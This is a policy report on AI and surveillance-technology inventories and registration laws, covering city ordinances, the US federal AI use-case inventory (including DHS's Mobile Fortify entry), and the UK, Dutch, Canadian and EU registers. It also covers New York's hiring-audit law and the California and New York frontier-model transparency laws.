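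### Which powers led to late filings

The quickest late filing came when an agency needed a council vote. Detroit's police had not submitted their report after at least two committee meetings, but produced it within two days of the council president's request. No court or auditor was involved. The council could have made better use of its vote by delaying it until the public had also had the report for 14 days.

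San Francisco's list suggests that a block on purchases works similarly. Departments need a policy before most new purchases but can keep an old tool without one, and almost all the missing policies are for old tools. This evidence is limited because the list would omit any tool that a department bought without telling anyone.

Lawsuits have a mixed record. The board approved the private-camera policy nearly two years after the activists sued. Secure Justice's notice had much less visible effect. By March 2026 the board had not approved the police drafts on phone extraction and tracking devices, and most of the other older police tools had no reviewed draft.

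Audits have so far done less to produce missing policies. The number of San Francisco technologies with an approved policy had not risen by March 2026, five months after the audit came out. Five months is a short time to judge an audit, but in its response the city set no date for clearing the backlog.

Agencies therefore seem most likely to file when they must do so to get something they want. A council has no such leverage over a tool an agency has already paid for, unless the law sets a date when the agency must stop using it. San Diego's ordinance set such a date, but the council extended it by three years when departments were about to miss it.

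## Inventories of AI used by governments

National governments also keep lists of their own AI systems, usually without giving a legislature a vote on the entries. The largest is in the United States. Unlike San Francisco's ordinance, the current federal rules, which date from April 2025, set a deadline. After 3 April 2026, an agency must switch off any risky system that does not meet the required standards. The federal list can therefore show whether a government will stop its own systems when nobody outside can force it to.

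### Who has to file

The federal inventory began with an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2020. Congress required it by law in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, issues the instructions for it.

The rules now in force are in a memorandum by OMB's director, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Each agency must list its AI "use cases" at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public version. A use case is a purpose for which an agency uses AI, so one product used for two purposes can have two entries. Each agency's chief AI officer maintains the list.

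The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to file. The memo also excludes most basic research and AI that is part of a national security system. The Defense Department has counted its own uses and had 378 in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

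The definition of AI covers any system that learns from data, however simple, so an ordinary statistical regression qualifies. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people. An agency could therefore cut off someone's benefits with a badly designed hand-written formula, and the formula would not belong on the list.

Agencies that file inventories can still omit information. The Justice Department said it had withheld some information because of legal restrictions on sharing it, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

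### The early inventories

The first inventories were poor. In December 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University reported that about half the agencies they examined had not published an inventory.

A year later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, of which about 200 were in operation. Five of the 20 inventories were comprehensive. The other 15 had missing or wrong data, and two included systems the agencies later decided were not AI.

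The 2020 order had also required agencies to plan how they would bring each AI application into line with its principles, or retire it. Three years later, GAO found that several agencies, including Homeland Security and Health and Human Services, still had no such plan.

A separate GAO audit found that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not verify whether the systems on its inventory were AI. One of the two cybersecurity uses it had listed was not. DHS added facial comparison to the inventory in November 2023. EPIC's *Homeland Security adds facial comparison, machine learning uses to AI inventory* (2023) quotes the group's lawyer Ben Winters, who called the lateness and gaps "concerning" and said that such inventories are only as valuable as agencies' compliance with them.

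DHS's list then grew from 67 uses in 2023 to 158 active uses in the next edition, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. But the department's inspector general found that DHS had left another 66 uses off the public list without a formal justification, even though they were on an internal inventory, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). This was an unusually good check on completeness because the auditors could compare the public list with the department's own, whereas San Francisco's auditors had only the lists that departments had given the city. The internal list may also be incomplete, so 66 is a minimum.

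### A duty to stop

Under the current memo, stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that an agency uses as a "principal basis" for decisions or actions that have legal force or substantially affect people's rights or safety. An agency that uses such a system must do seven things:

1. test it before deployment, in conditions that reflect real use;
2. complete an impact assessment, which covers the purpose, the data, the costs and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights;
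3. monitor its performance and any harm after deployment;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
6. give the people it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
7. let users and the public send feedback.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all of this. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

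Agencies can avoid the requirement in two ways. The chief AI officer may waive a practice after deciding in writing that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year and tell OMB about it within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the explicit duty to disclose waivers is new. Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them, and people can opt in or out when possible.

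The Biden administration's 2024 memo had much the same structure, including the duty to stop. Friedler and Selbst (2025) compare the two texts in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* and find the continuity more striking than the changes. Friedler worked on the earlier policy in the Biden White House. Among the changes, agencies no longer have to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision or let people opt out of such decisions. Without notice, people may not know that AI was involved, which makes a right to appeal much less useful.

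The agency supervises itself, which is the obvious weakness. The chief AI officer works for the agency, and so does the "independent" reviewer of the impact assessment, who only needs to have had no part in developing the system. OMB is outside the agency but inside the same administration, which says in the memo that it aims to accelerate the use of AI. By its own terms, the memo creates no rights for the public, so a resident cannot rely on it in court as San Franciscans can with their ordinance. The remaining checks are inspectors general, GAO, Congress and the press, and the memo gives none of them the power to order a system shut off.

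### What the 2025 inventory contains

OMB published the combined inventory for 2025 in April 2026. It lists 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, and 1,818 of those uses were deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

News reports differ on how fast the list grew. Global Government Forum gives an increase of 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* is consistent with the 2024 total of 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. The two 2024 totals probably come from different versions of that year's inventory. If so, the larger one is the better basis for comparison.

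Part of the increase comes only from better reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but the agency told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much and that it had started to include research and development projects. Without NASA, the government's total rose by about 51%, from 2,115 to 3,186. The Energy Department's list has also grown and shrunk as the department changed its view of what counts as research. A rising total is therefore weak evidence that agencies are using more AI, and even weaker evidence that their use of it is better controlled.

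About 9% of the entries, or roughly 325, are for uses that agencies had retired. This figure measures something different from the much lower rate at which city councils reject proposals. Agencies retire software because a trial failed, a contract ended or something better came along, and the "retired" label does not distinguish these cases from systems stopped because they were harmful.

Some entries also became less informative. Friedler told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had described in 2024 how it managed risks to veterans, and that much of this detail was missing in 2025. She accepted that the department might still be taking the same care without describing it publicly. Some agencies also don't keep the required identification number for each use, so a reader may be unable to tell whether a system has disappeared or been renamed. San Francisco's list has the same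 problem.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report some uses through a form but still requires them to list every high-impact use individually.

### Deciding what is high-impact

About 12% of the 2025 entries are high-impact. In 2024, about 16% fell into the two categories that "high-impact" replaced.

Under the memo, certain kinds of use are presumed to be high-impact, including many in law enforcement and many that rely on biometrics. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to the chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition. Agencies did this for 110 uses, about one in five of those that were either high-impact or presumed to be.

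DHS used the exception at a much higher rate than the rest of the government. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, DHS's January 2026 list had 51 active high-impact uses and 46 that it had presumed high-impact but then determined were not. DHS therefore exempted about 47% of these uses, compared with about 14% for the rest of the government, assuming the combined inventory has the same DHS numbers.

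Most of DHS's explanations rest on the words "principal basis". One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the company Palantir that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to extract addresses from records such as warrants and rap sheets. DHS reasons that the tool produces only addresses, and that officers check each lead before deciding what to do.

DHS may be right on a literal reading, since officers don't arrest someone merely because software found an address. But the address determines where they go. If it is wrong, the people there may face armed officers because of the error, even if an officer reviewed the lead first. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact even with human oversight, so pointing to an officer's review is an incomplete answer.

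Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher who analysed the inventory, called the definition "extremely narrow". Friedler would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is much easier to determine. That test would cover many more systems, perhaps including some that hardly matter, and agencies would need more staff to assess them.

The problem extends beyond DHS. In September 2026, an inspector general told the Small Business Administration to classify its high-impact uses better and set up an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The memo had given large agencies until July 2025 to convene such a board.

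### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration officers use to identify people they meet. An officer photographs a person's face, and the app sends the image to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which search government records for the same face. The app can also send fingerprints and photographs of identity documents. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, and that agents have used images from them while detaining American protesters.

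It is a good test of the inventory because it is powerful, new, and used on people who cannot refuse it, and an inventory should reveal such systems.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2025 | ICE begins using the app |
| 26 June 2025 | 404 Media reveals it from leaked emails |
| July 2025 | DHS updates its inventory without listing the app |
| November 2025 | Civil liberties groups write a joint letter about it |
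| 28 January 2026 | The app first appears in the inventory |
| 3 April 2026 | Deadline for high-impact uses to comply or stop |
| 12 June 2026 | An updated entry lists it as deployed, with monitoring in place |

The app therefore appeared in the inventory about eight months after it was deployed and seven months after the press reported on it. The memo only encourages agencies to update their lists during the year, so a system can run for many months before its entry is due. Because of the 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025, OMB moved the publication date from 2 December to 28 January, but even the December date would have been more than six months after the app went into use.

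Privacy documents did not make up for the gaps in AI inventories. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) describes an internal DHS analysis that concluded the app needed a privacy impact assessment, a separate document under federal privacy rules. The privacy officers then decided that existing documents were sufficient, so ICE did not write an assessment specifically for the app. New York's police reasoned similarly when they applied an old camera policy to new robots.

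The January entry added the start date and the first official confirmation that the Japanese company NEC supplied the face-recognition technology, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. DHS also classed the app as high-impact, so the duty to comply or stop applied to it.

The entry's most important disclosure was that ICE had not finished the impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts, even though it had been using the app for eight months. ICE also had not completed its monitoring plans, created a suitable fail-safe, or set up an appeals process. Leaked emails can show that a tool exists, but here the agency itself admitted that it had deployed the tool before doing the required work.

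Other parts of the entry read more like advertising. *AI Use Case Inventory*, an online copy of DHS's data, lists the expected benefits as faster and more efficient identification to support immigration enforcement, investigations and help for victims. A reader would also want to know how often the app identifies the wrong person.

### What followed the Mobile Fortify entry

ICE kept using the app. The June update lists it as deployed, and the response to the question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights is "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". The safeguards were previously listed as unfinished and are now listed as finished. EconoTimes notes that the entry includes no monitoring results or performance rate, so an outsider cannot judge whether the safeguards work.

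It is also unclear what happened between 3 April and the update. If the safeguards were incomplete at the deadline, the memo required ICE to stop using the app unless a waiver covered the missing ones. ICE may have completed them on time but published late. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology raised the same question about every use whose safeguards DHS had filled in late, and DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

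According to the June entry, ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which belong to CBP. This split makes it harder to say who is responsible. The memo requires an agency without access to a model's code to test it in other ways, for instance by running queries and checking the answers. CBP may have done adequate tests for both agencies, but an error rate measured at an airport desk, with good lighting and a cooperative traveller, would be a poor guide to the app's accuracy on a dark street.

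Officers used Mobile Fortify during the large immigration operation in Minnesota in early 2026 (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026, *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*). The government was also extending face recognition to local police. CBP launched a related app for them in November 2025 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*). *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June 2026 that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks immigration status from a face. The inventory entry evidently did not make the government more cautious about the technology.

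Two outside reviews of DHS's inventory applied different tests and reached different conclusions. GAO checked whether DHS had filled in the required fields, and in February 2026 it found that the January list contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) asked whether the public could assess the systems' risks. They argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards. Similarly, New York's police policies covered every required heading but were mostly too vague to audit.

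### What DHS changed after the deadline

Mobile Fortify is only one entry. A fairer test of the duty to stop is what happened to DHS's other high-impact systems. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compares the January list with the update, which DHS posted in July, more than three months after the deadline:

| System | January 2026 | July 2026 |
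|---|---|---|
| ICE's "Hurricane Score" | High-impact, in use since 2019 | Retired |
| ICE's résumé-screening tool | High-impact, in use since January | Retired |
| ICE's licence plate tool | High-impact, safeguards in progress | Returned to pilot, safeguard fields blank |
| CBP's mobile identity tool for travellers | High-impact, safeguards described | Determined not high-impact, safeguard fields blank |
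| Airport security's "Answer Engine" | Lower category | High-impact, safeguards described |

The Hurricane Score is the best candidate for a system that an agency dropped because of the rules. ICE used it for about seven years on people who were not in detention while their immigration cases were pending. It rated how likely each person was to run away, from one to five. ICE dropped it within a few months of the deadline for having impact assessments, monitoring and appeals in place. The timing suggests that ICE decided the tool was not worth the work of complying.

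That remains a guess, because DHS has given no public reason. Wirtschafter guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended. ICE may also have changed how it supervises people outside detention. If the rules did contribute, their effect would be larger than that of most amendments city councils have obtained, because the score affected decisions about people's liberty.

The résumé tool is weaker evidence that the inventory had an effect. It used a language model to score job applicants, and ICE retired it within about six months. NBC News had reported in January that an error in an AI screening tool sent recruits to field offices without training, though it is unclear whether this was the same tool. Embarrassment over that report, rather than the inventory, could explain why ICE retired the tool.

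An agency can satisfy the rules by reclassifying a system without altering it, as the licence plate and traveller tools show. DHS had described the licence plate tool as operational since September 2025, but ICE went back to calling it a pilot. Pilots are exempt from the safeguards if their scale and duration are limited. CBP reclassified the traveller tool without giving a reason and erased the information it had published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology complained that "the file gets thinner" as soon as DHS decides a system is less risky than it thought.

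This gives agencies a bad incentive to relabel high-impact systems, similar to the one that rewarded San Francisco's police for not filing. An agency that keeps a system in the high-impact category has to do seven things and report on them, but it can relabel the system by writing one explanation, which in this case the public did not get to see. OMB could weaken the incentive by requiring agencies to publish the explanation in the inventory entry and leave the earlier safeguard information in place.

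Like DHS, several other agencies edited their lists around April 2026, and some removed the high-impact label from a system, according to FedScoop. Some of these changes were surely right. NASA first identified three uses as potentially high-impact, concluded after assessing them that they were not, and has since listed one. But outsiders have no good way to tell a correction from an evasion, and FedScoop's accounts of the deadline describe no case in which OMB ordered an agency to switch off a system.

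### California's empty list

A 2023 California law required the state's Department of Technology to list all "high-risk automated decision systems" that state agencies used or planned to use. In 2025 the department reported that there were none.

The department had surveyed nearly 200 state bodies and relied on their answers. Its chief technology officer told the news site CalMatters that the state knows only what departments report, because it can't tell even from a contract how a department uses a product.

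CalMatters pointed to systems that seem to fit the definition. The state's prison department gives inmates scores that predict whether they will reoffend. The unemployment agency used software to flag suspicious claims during the pandemic, and at the end of 2020 it suspended payments on 1.1 million claims. About 600,000 of those later turned out to be legitimate. The agency might no longer have been using that tool in 2025, and prison officials might argue that they use the scores to guide rehabilitation, not to make decisions. Still, it is very hard to believe that a government as large as California's had no qualifying system.

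The federal "principal basis" test produced more than 400 high-impact entries, while California's test produced none. A vague or narrow definition can't explain California's result. The state's law covers systems that "assist or replace" human discretion in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions about employment, health care and criminal justice. That is broader than the federal test and close to what Friedler recommends.

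The design of the inventory is a more likely explanation. Federal agencies must list nearly all their AI and then classify it, so a critic can find ELITE in the inventory and dispute its label. California asked only for high-risk systems, so when an agency answered "none", critics had no entry to dispute. Federal agencies must also justify each exception to a list of uses presumed to be high-impact, while a Californian official could simply decide that the question didn't apply.

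A state could get a better answer without a new definition. It could ask agencies to list every system that scores, ranks or flags people, and let a central office decide which are high-risk. It could also send that office a list of relevant contracts.

### Registers in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Canada

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in to describe how an algorithmic tool works and how it affects decisions. The government introduced it in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024, by policy rather than by statute.

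The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no central department had registered a tool in the months since registration became mandatory. Departments published a batch of records in December, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in January 2025. An earlier National Audit Office survey had found 74 AI uses deployed in the public bodies that replied. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the standard does not cover every kind of AI and some records came from outside central government, but the register was clearly far from complete.

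The timing suggests that press attention did more than the mandate to produce the December records, though departments may already have been preparing them. The mandate had no penalty, and departments could buy or use a tool without a record. American cities got filings mainly when an agency needed something in return, and the British experience is consistent with that.

Dutch registers grew with less legal compulsion. Amsterdam's register began with a handful of systems, such as software for parking enforcement and complaints about public spaces. A national register followed in December 2022, but there was no general legal duty to use it.

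Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen criticised Amsterdam's and Helsinki's registers in *Dutch Comfort*, a reply to an approving editorial by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. They argue that such registers make government AI seem normal by taking it out of its political context, and call the result "ethics theater". They worry mainly that a list of harmless city systems could distract people from the digital welfare state. Dutch authorities had used automated risk scoring to look for benefit fraud, with disastrous results for many families.

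The objection applies to any register that lists systems already chosen. An entry can explain how a fraud-scoring tool works, but it presupposes that the government should be scoring people for fraud. A law requiring approval at least gives someone a chance to ask whether it should. But critics have to know that fraud scoring exists before they can contest it, and a complete register would help with that. Cath and Jansen's argument is therefore strongest against a short, selective register like Amsterdam's first one.

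Canada relies more on assessments than on lists. Since 2020 a federal directive has required departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate administrative decisions. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as peer review and a final decision by a human. Departments must publish the assessment results.

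In Canada too, an outside count of government systems far exceeded the number of published assessments. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden of Western University published a register of 303 automated tools in the Canadian government. Many of these tools would not have needed an assessment, because the directive covers only certain decisions. In November 2025 the government launched its own AI register, with more than 400 systems. The researchers had shown that such a list was possible, but it is hard to establish whether they prompted the official one.

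### Uses by managers, journalists and auditors

Supporters of inventories can accept much of this criticism and still think the lists are worth keeping. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues that inventories help agencies track what works and what is risky, build public trust, and tell vendors what the government needs. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* treats the list as a way to see an agency expanding its surveillance powers, which is a reason to keep publishing it even when the entries are alarming.

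The claim about management is plausible, because a department cannot assess the risks of systems it does not know it has, but the evidence is thin. The airport security agency's "Answer Engine" went live in June 2026 with the high-impact label and an account of its safeguards, so DHS's review can make a classification stricter. Dutch civil servants reported that registering a system made them think about its justification. This evidence does not show how often such thinking changes a decision.

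There is better evidence that outsiders use the lists. Shah (2025), in *Five Findings from an Analysis*, describes research by two advocacy groups, Just Futures Law and Mijente, on DHS's AI, including its inventory. Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide to the app of that name, cites the January 2026 inventory. It also cites a complaint that the Illinois attorney general filed on 12 January, about two weeks before the app's entry appeared, so at least one legal challenge was possible without that entry.

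Reporters have used the data to find patterns that no single leak would show. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) found that ICE's uses had nearly doubled in a year, to 51, and that ICE and CBP together made up more than half of the department's total. MeriTalk counted 30 uses of facial recognition. The lists are especially useful for comparison over time. FedScoop, for example, could show what DHS had deleted only because the January version was public.

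That comparison also showed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews for a year before the public list reported it as in use. The January version described the tool as not yet deployed, but the updated list gives its start date as June 2025. Bowman called the corrected entry "what a good disclosure looks like", because it names the vendor, the risks and the steps ICE took to reduce them. Someone whose interview went wrong in 2025 because of a bad translation could now find out that AI was involved, but the disclosure probably came too late for them to raise it at the time.

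## Registration duties for companies and frontier models

Companies build most AI and use much of it, but government inventories include their products only when a public agency uses them. Laws that require companies to file are newer, and most have produced little evidence so far. The main exception is a New York City law on hiring software, in force since July 2023.

### New York City's hiring law

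Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants, or staff seeking promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers post the audits themselves and there is no central list, so anyone checking compliance has to look at one employer at a time.

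The audit compares how often the tool favours different groups. If the tool passes 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, women have an impact ratio of 0.75 (30 ÷ 40). American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 only requires disclosure. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require employers to act when an audit finds a disparity. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules specify what to report and which data to use, but let auditors decide how to examine the algorithm and interpret the evidence.

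In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues measured compliance by having 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. Eighteen employers had posted an audit, and 13 a notice to applicants. Another count, cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found only 19 audits in the law's first six months.

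Each of the other 373 employers may have no hiring software, may have a tool that it considers exempt, or may be breaking the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors. Each employer decides whether its own hiring meets this test, and it doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided.

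Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance". It means that the true compliance rate could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 employers had covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 that complied had them.

Employers' discretion may also skew the published audits. Nearly all the audits in the study reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that even-handed, or employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not apply to them. Dropping a biased tool would be a success for the law, but outsiders can't tell whether an employer dropped the tool or kept using it without publishing the audit.

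The city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, has struggled with the same problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit describing its enforcement as "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the agency had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's notice, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

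The auditors found 17 potential violations where the agency found one, which suggests that the agency could find many more problems by looking harder. It has agreed to most of the audit's recommendations. But potential violations may not be actual ones, and reading employers' websites more closely won't show how much weight a manager gave to a score.

A simple improvement would be to require every large employer to file a short statement on whether it uses software to score candidates, even if the answer is no. Failing to file would then be a violation, as would filing a false answer. Someone would also have to check the statements, because California's state agencies answered a similar question by reporting no systems at all, which is implausible. Software vendors' customer lists could help identify which employers use hiring tools, just as purchase records help identify what equipment police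 use.

### The European database

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires a central database of "high-risk" AI systems used for purposes listed in its Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and border control.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must register itself and the system before putting the system on the market. The entry describes the system's purpose, the data it uses and how it works, and includes the instructions for use. A public body that uses a high-risk system must also register that use. Its entry links to the provider's entry and summarises the body's assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection.

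Private companies that use high-risk systems have no duty to register, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A job applicant will therefore be able to look up a hiring tool and read its maker's description, but not find out which employers use it. New York's law, by contrast, is meant to reveal the employers.

Police, migration and border systems go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Under Article 49, these entries also omit the description of the data and operating logic, and public bodies leave out the summaries of their assessments. The need to keep information from suspects may be a good reason to hide an entry from the public, but it is a weak reason to give supervisors less information. Fear of a data breach might be a better reason.

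The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Under the EU AI Act, a provider can register a system and start selling it without anyone having to read the entry. For most Annex III systems, the provider also checks its own compliance with the Act. Authorities can order a company to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules, and the database could help them decide which systems to investigate. These powers give the registry more force than New York's hiring law, although authorities would normally act after the system was already in use.

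### Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk

A system can be on the Annex III list of purposes and still escape the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk and meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human judgement unless a person properly reviews it;
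- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. For other systems, the provider decides whether they qualify, much as San Francisco's sheriff certifies his department's own exemptions. But the provider must still register any system it exempts. This requirement is clever because it gives critics an entry to dispute, as the US federal inventory does.

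The Commission proposed abolishing this duty in its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared it would create an enforcement loophole. The companies' complaint was reasonable, since the duty makes them file paperwork about systems that may be harmless. But without it, the list would omit systems that companies had wrongly exempted as well as those they had exempted correctly.

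The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both restored the duty (*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), calls registration of these systems "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. But it deletes two of the nine items in the entry: the list of countries where the system is available and the provider's short summary of why the system isn't high-risk.

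The second deletion is a loss because an entry will still name the condition the provider relies on, such as "preparatory task", but won't give the reasoning. A company that sells software to sort benefit claims into "routine" and "check further" might call this preparatory work, although someone whose claim is marked "check further" could wait months for money. The provider must keep a written assessment, and national authorities can ask for it, but a claimant or journalist can't. A summary of a few sentences would have been little extra work for the company, because it has to write the full assessment anyway.

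### A duty to register without a register

The omnibus also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. But it did not move the duty to register, which is in a different part of the same chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore records this duty as formally applicable from 2 August 2026.

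| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to register formally applies |
| Second half of 2027 | The Commission expects to open the database |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for Annex III high-risk systems apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for AI in regulated products apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems meant for public authorities |

Henning (2026) pointed out in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that companies might have had to register from August 2026, about a year before the database is due to exist. The Commission has put up a trial version of the site. A company could reasonably argue that it has nothing to register yet, because the article that defines "high-risk" has been postponed.

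The last date matters more in the long run. A system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit, it can keep selling the same model under the exemption. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in 2030. In Tech Policy Press' *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, said this gives companies "an incentive to put things on the market" early, especially the riskier systems.

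San Francisco's backlog of missing policies for older tools suggests that this worry is justified. The European exemption may do less damage because commercial software changes often and a significant redesign ends the exemption, although companies have a strong incentive to describe a redesign as minor.

### Frontier models and the power to stop a release

Hiring tools and benefit software have a known purpose, which tells a regulator what to ask. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can write code, give medical advice or help plan an attack, so rules for frontier models focus on the developer and the model's abilities. The rules differ greatly in what they make public and in whether anyone can stop a release:

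| Rules | What the public can read | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A list of models with systemic risk | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California and New York | Safety frameworks and a report on each release | Nobody, under these laws |
| China | A list of services that have completed filing | The internet regulator, in advance |
| US federal framework | Very little | The federal government, in practice |

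### The EU's list of general-purpose models

Article 52 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to notify the Commission. The law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer must give notice within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will reach it. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, the notice can be due before the model is finished. Most city ordinances apply later, because they usually depend on a purchase.

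The developer may argue that its model is not that risky despite its size, but the Commission decides, so self-assessment has less influence here than for high-risk systems. The Commission can also designate a model the developer did not report.

The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Act doesn't specify how much information the list must contain. The public would learn little from a bare list of names, because nearly everyone who follows AI could already name most of the models. The confidential information that developers give the Commission is more useful, particularly because the Commission can order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

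### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The two laws have identical requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

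The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows how the system works. A large developer must publish:

- **A safety framework.** It describes how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them, and how it secures the model. The developer reviews it at least once a year.
- **A transparency report for each new model.** It is due by the time of release, and also for a "substantially modified" version. It covers intended uses and restrictions, and summarises the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.

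The developer may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information but must, as far as it safely can, describe and justify what it removed. It must keep the full text for five years.

Developers send other information only to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. They report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and, every three months, submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's freedom-of-information law does not apply to these documents. From 2028 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents.

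New York also has something close to a register of developers. A large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it at least every two years. The office publishes the list of developers that have filed. But the statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and doesn't list the developer's models.

The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about 0.07% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, or breaks its own safety framework. Residents can't sue under the Act.

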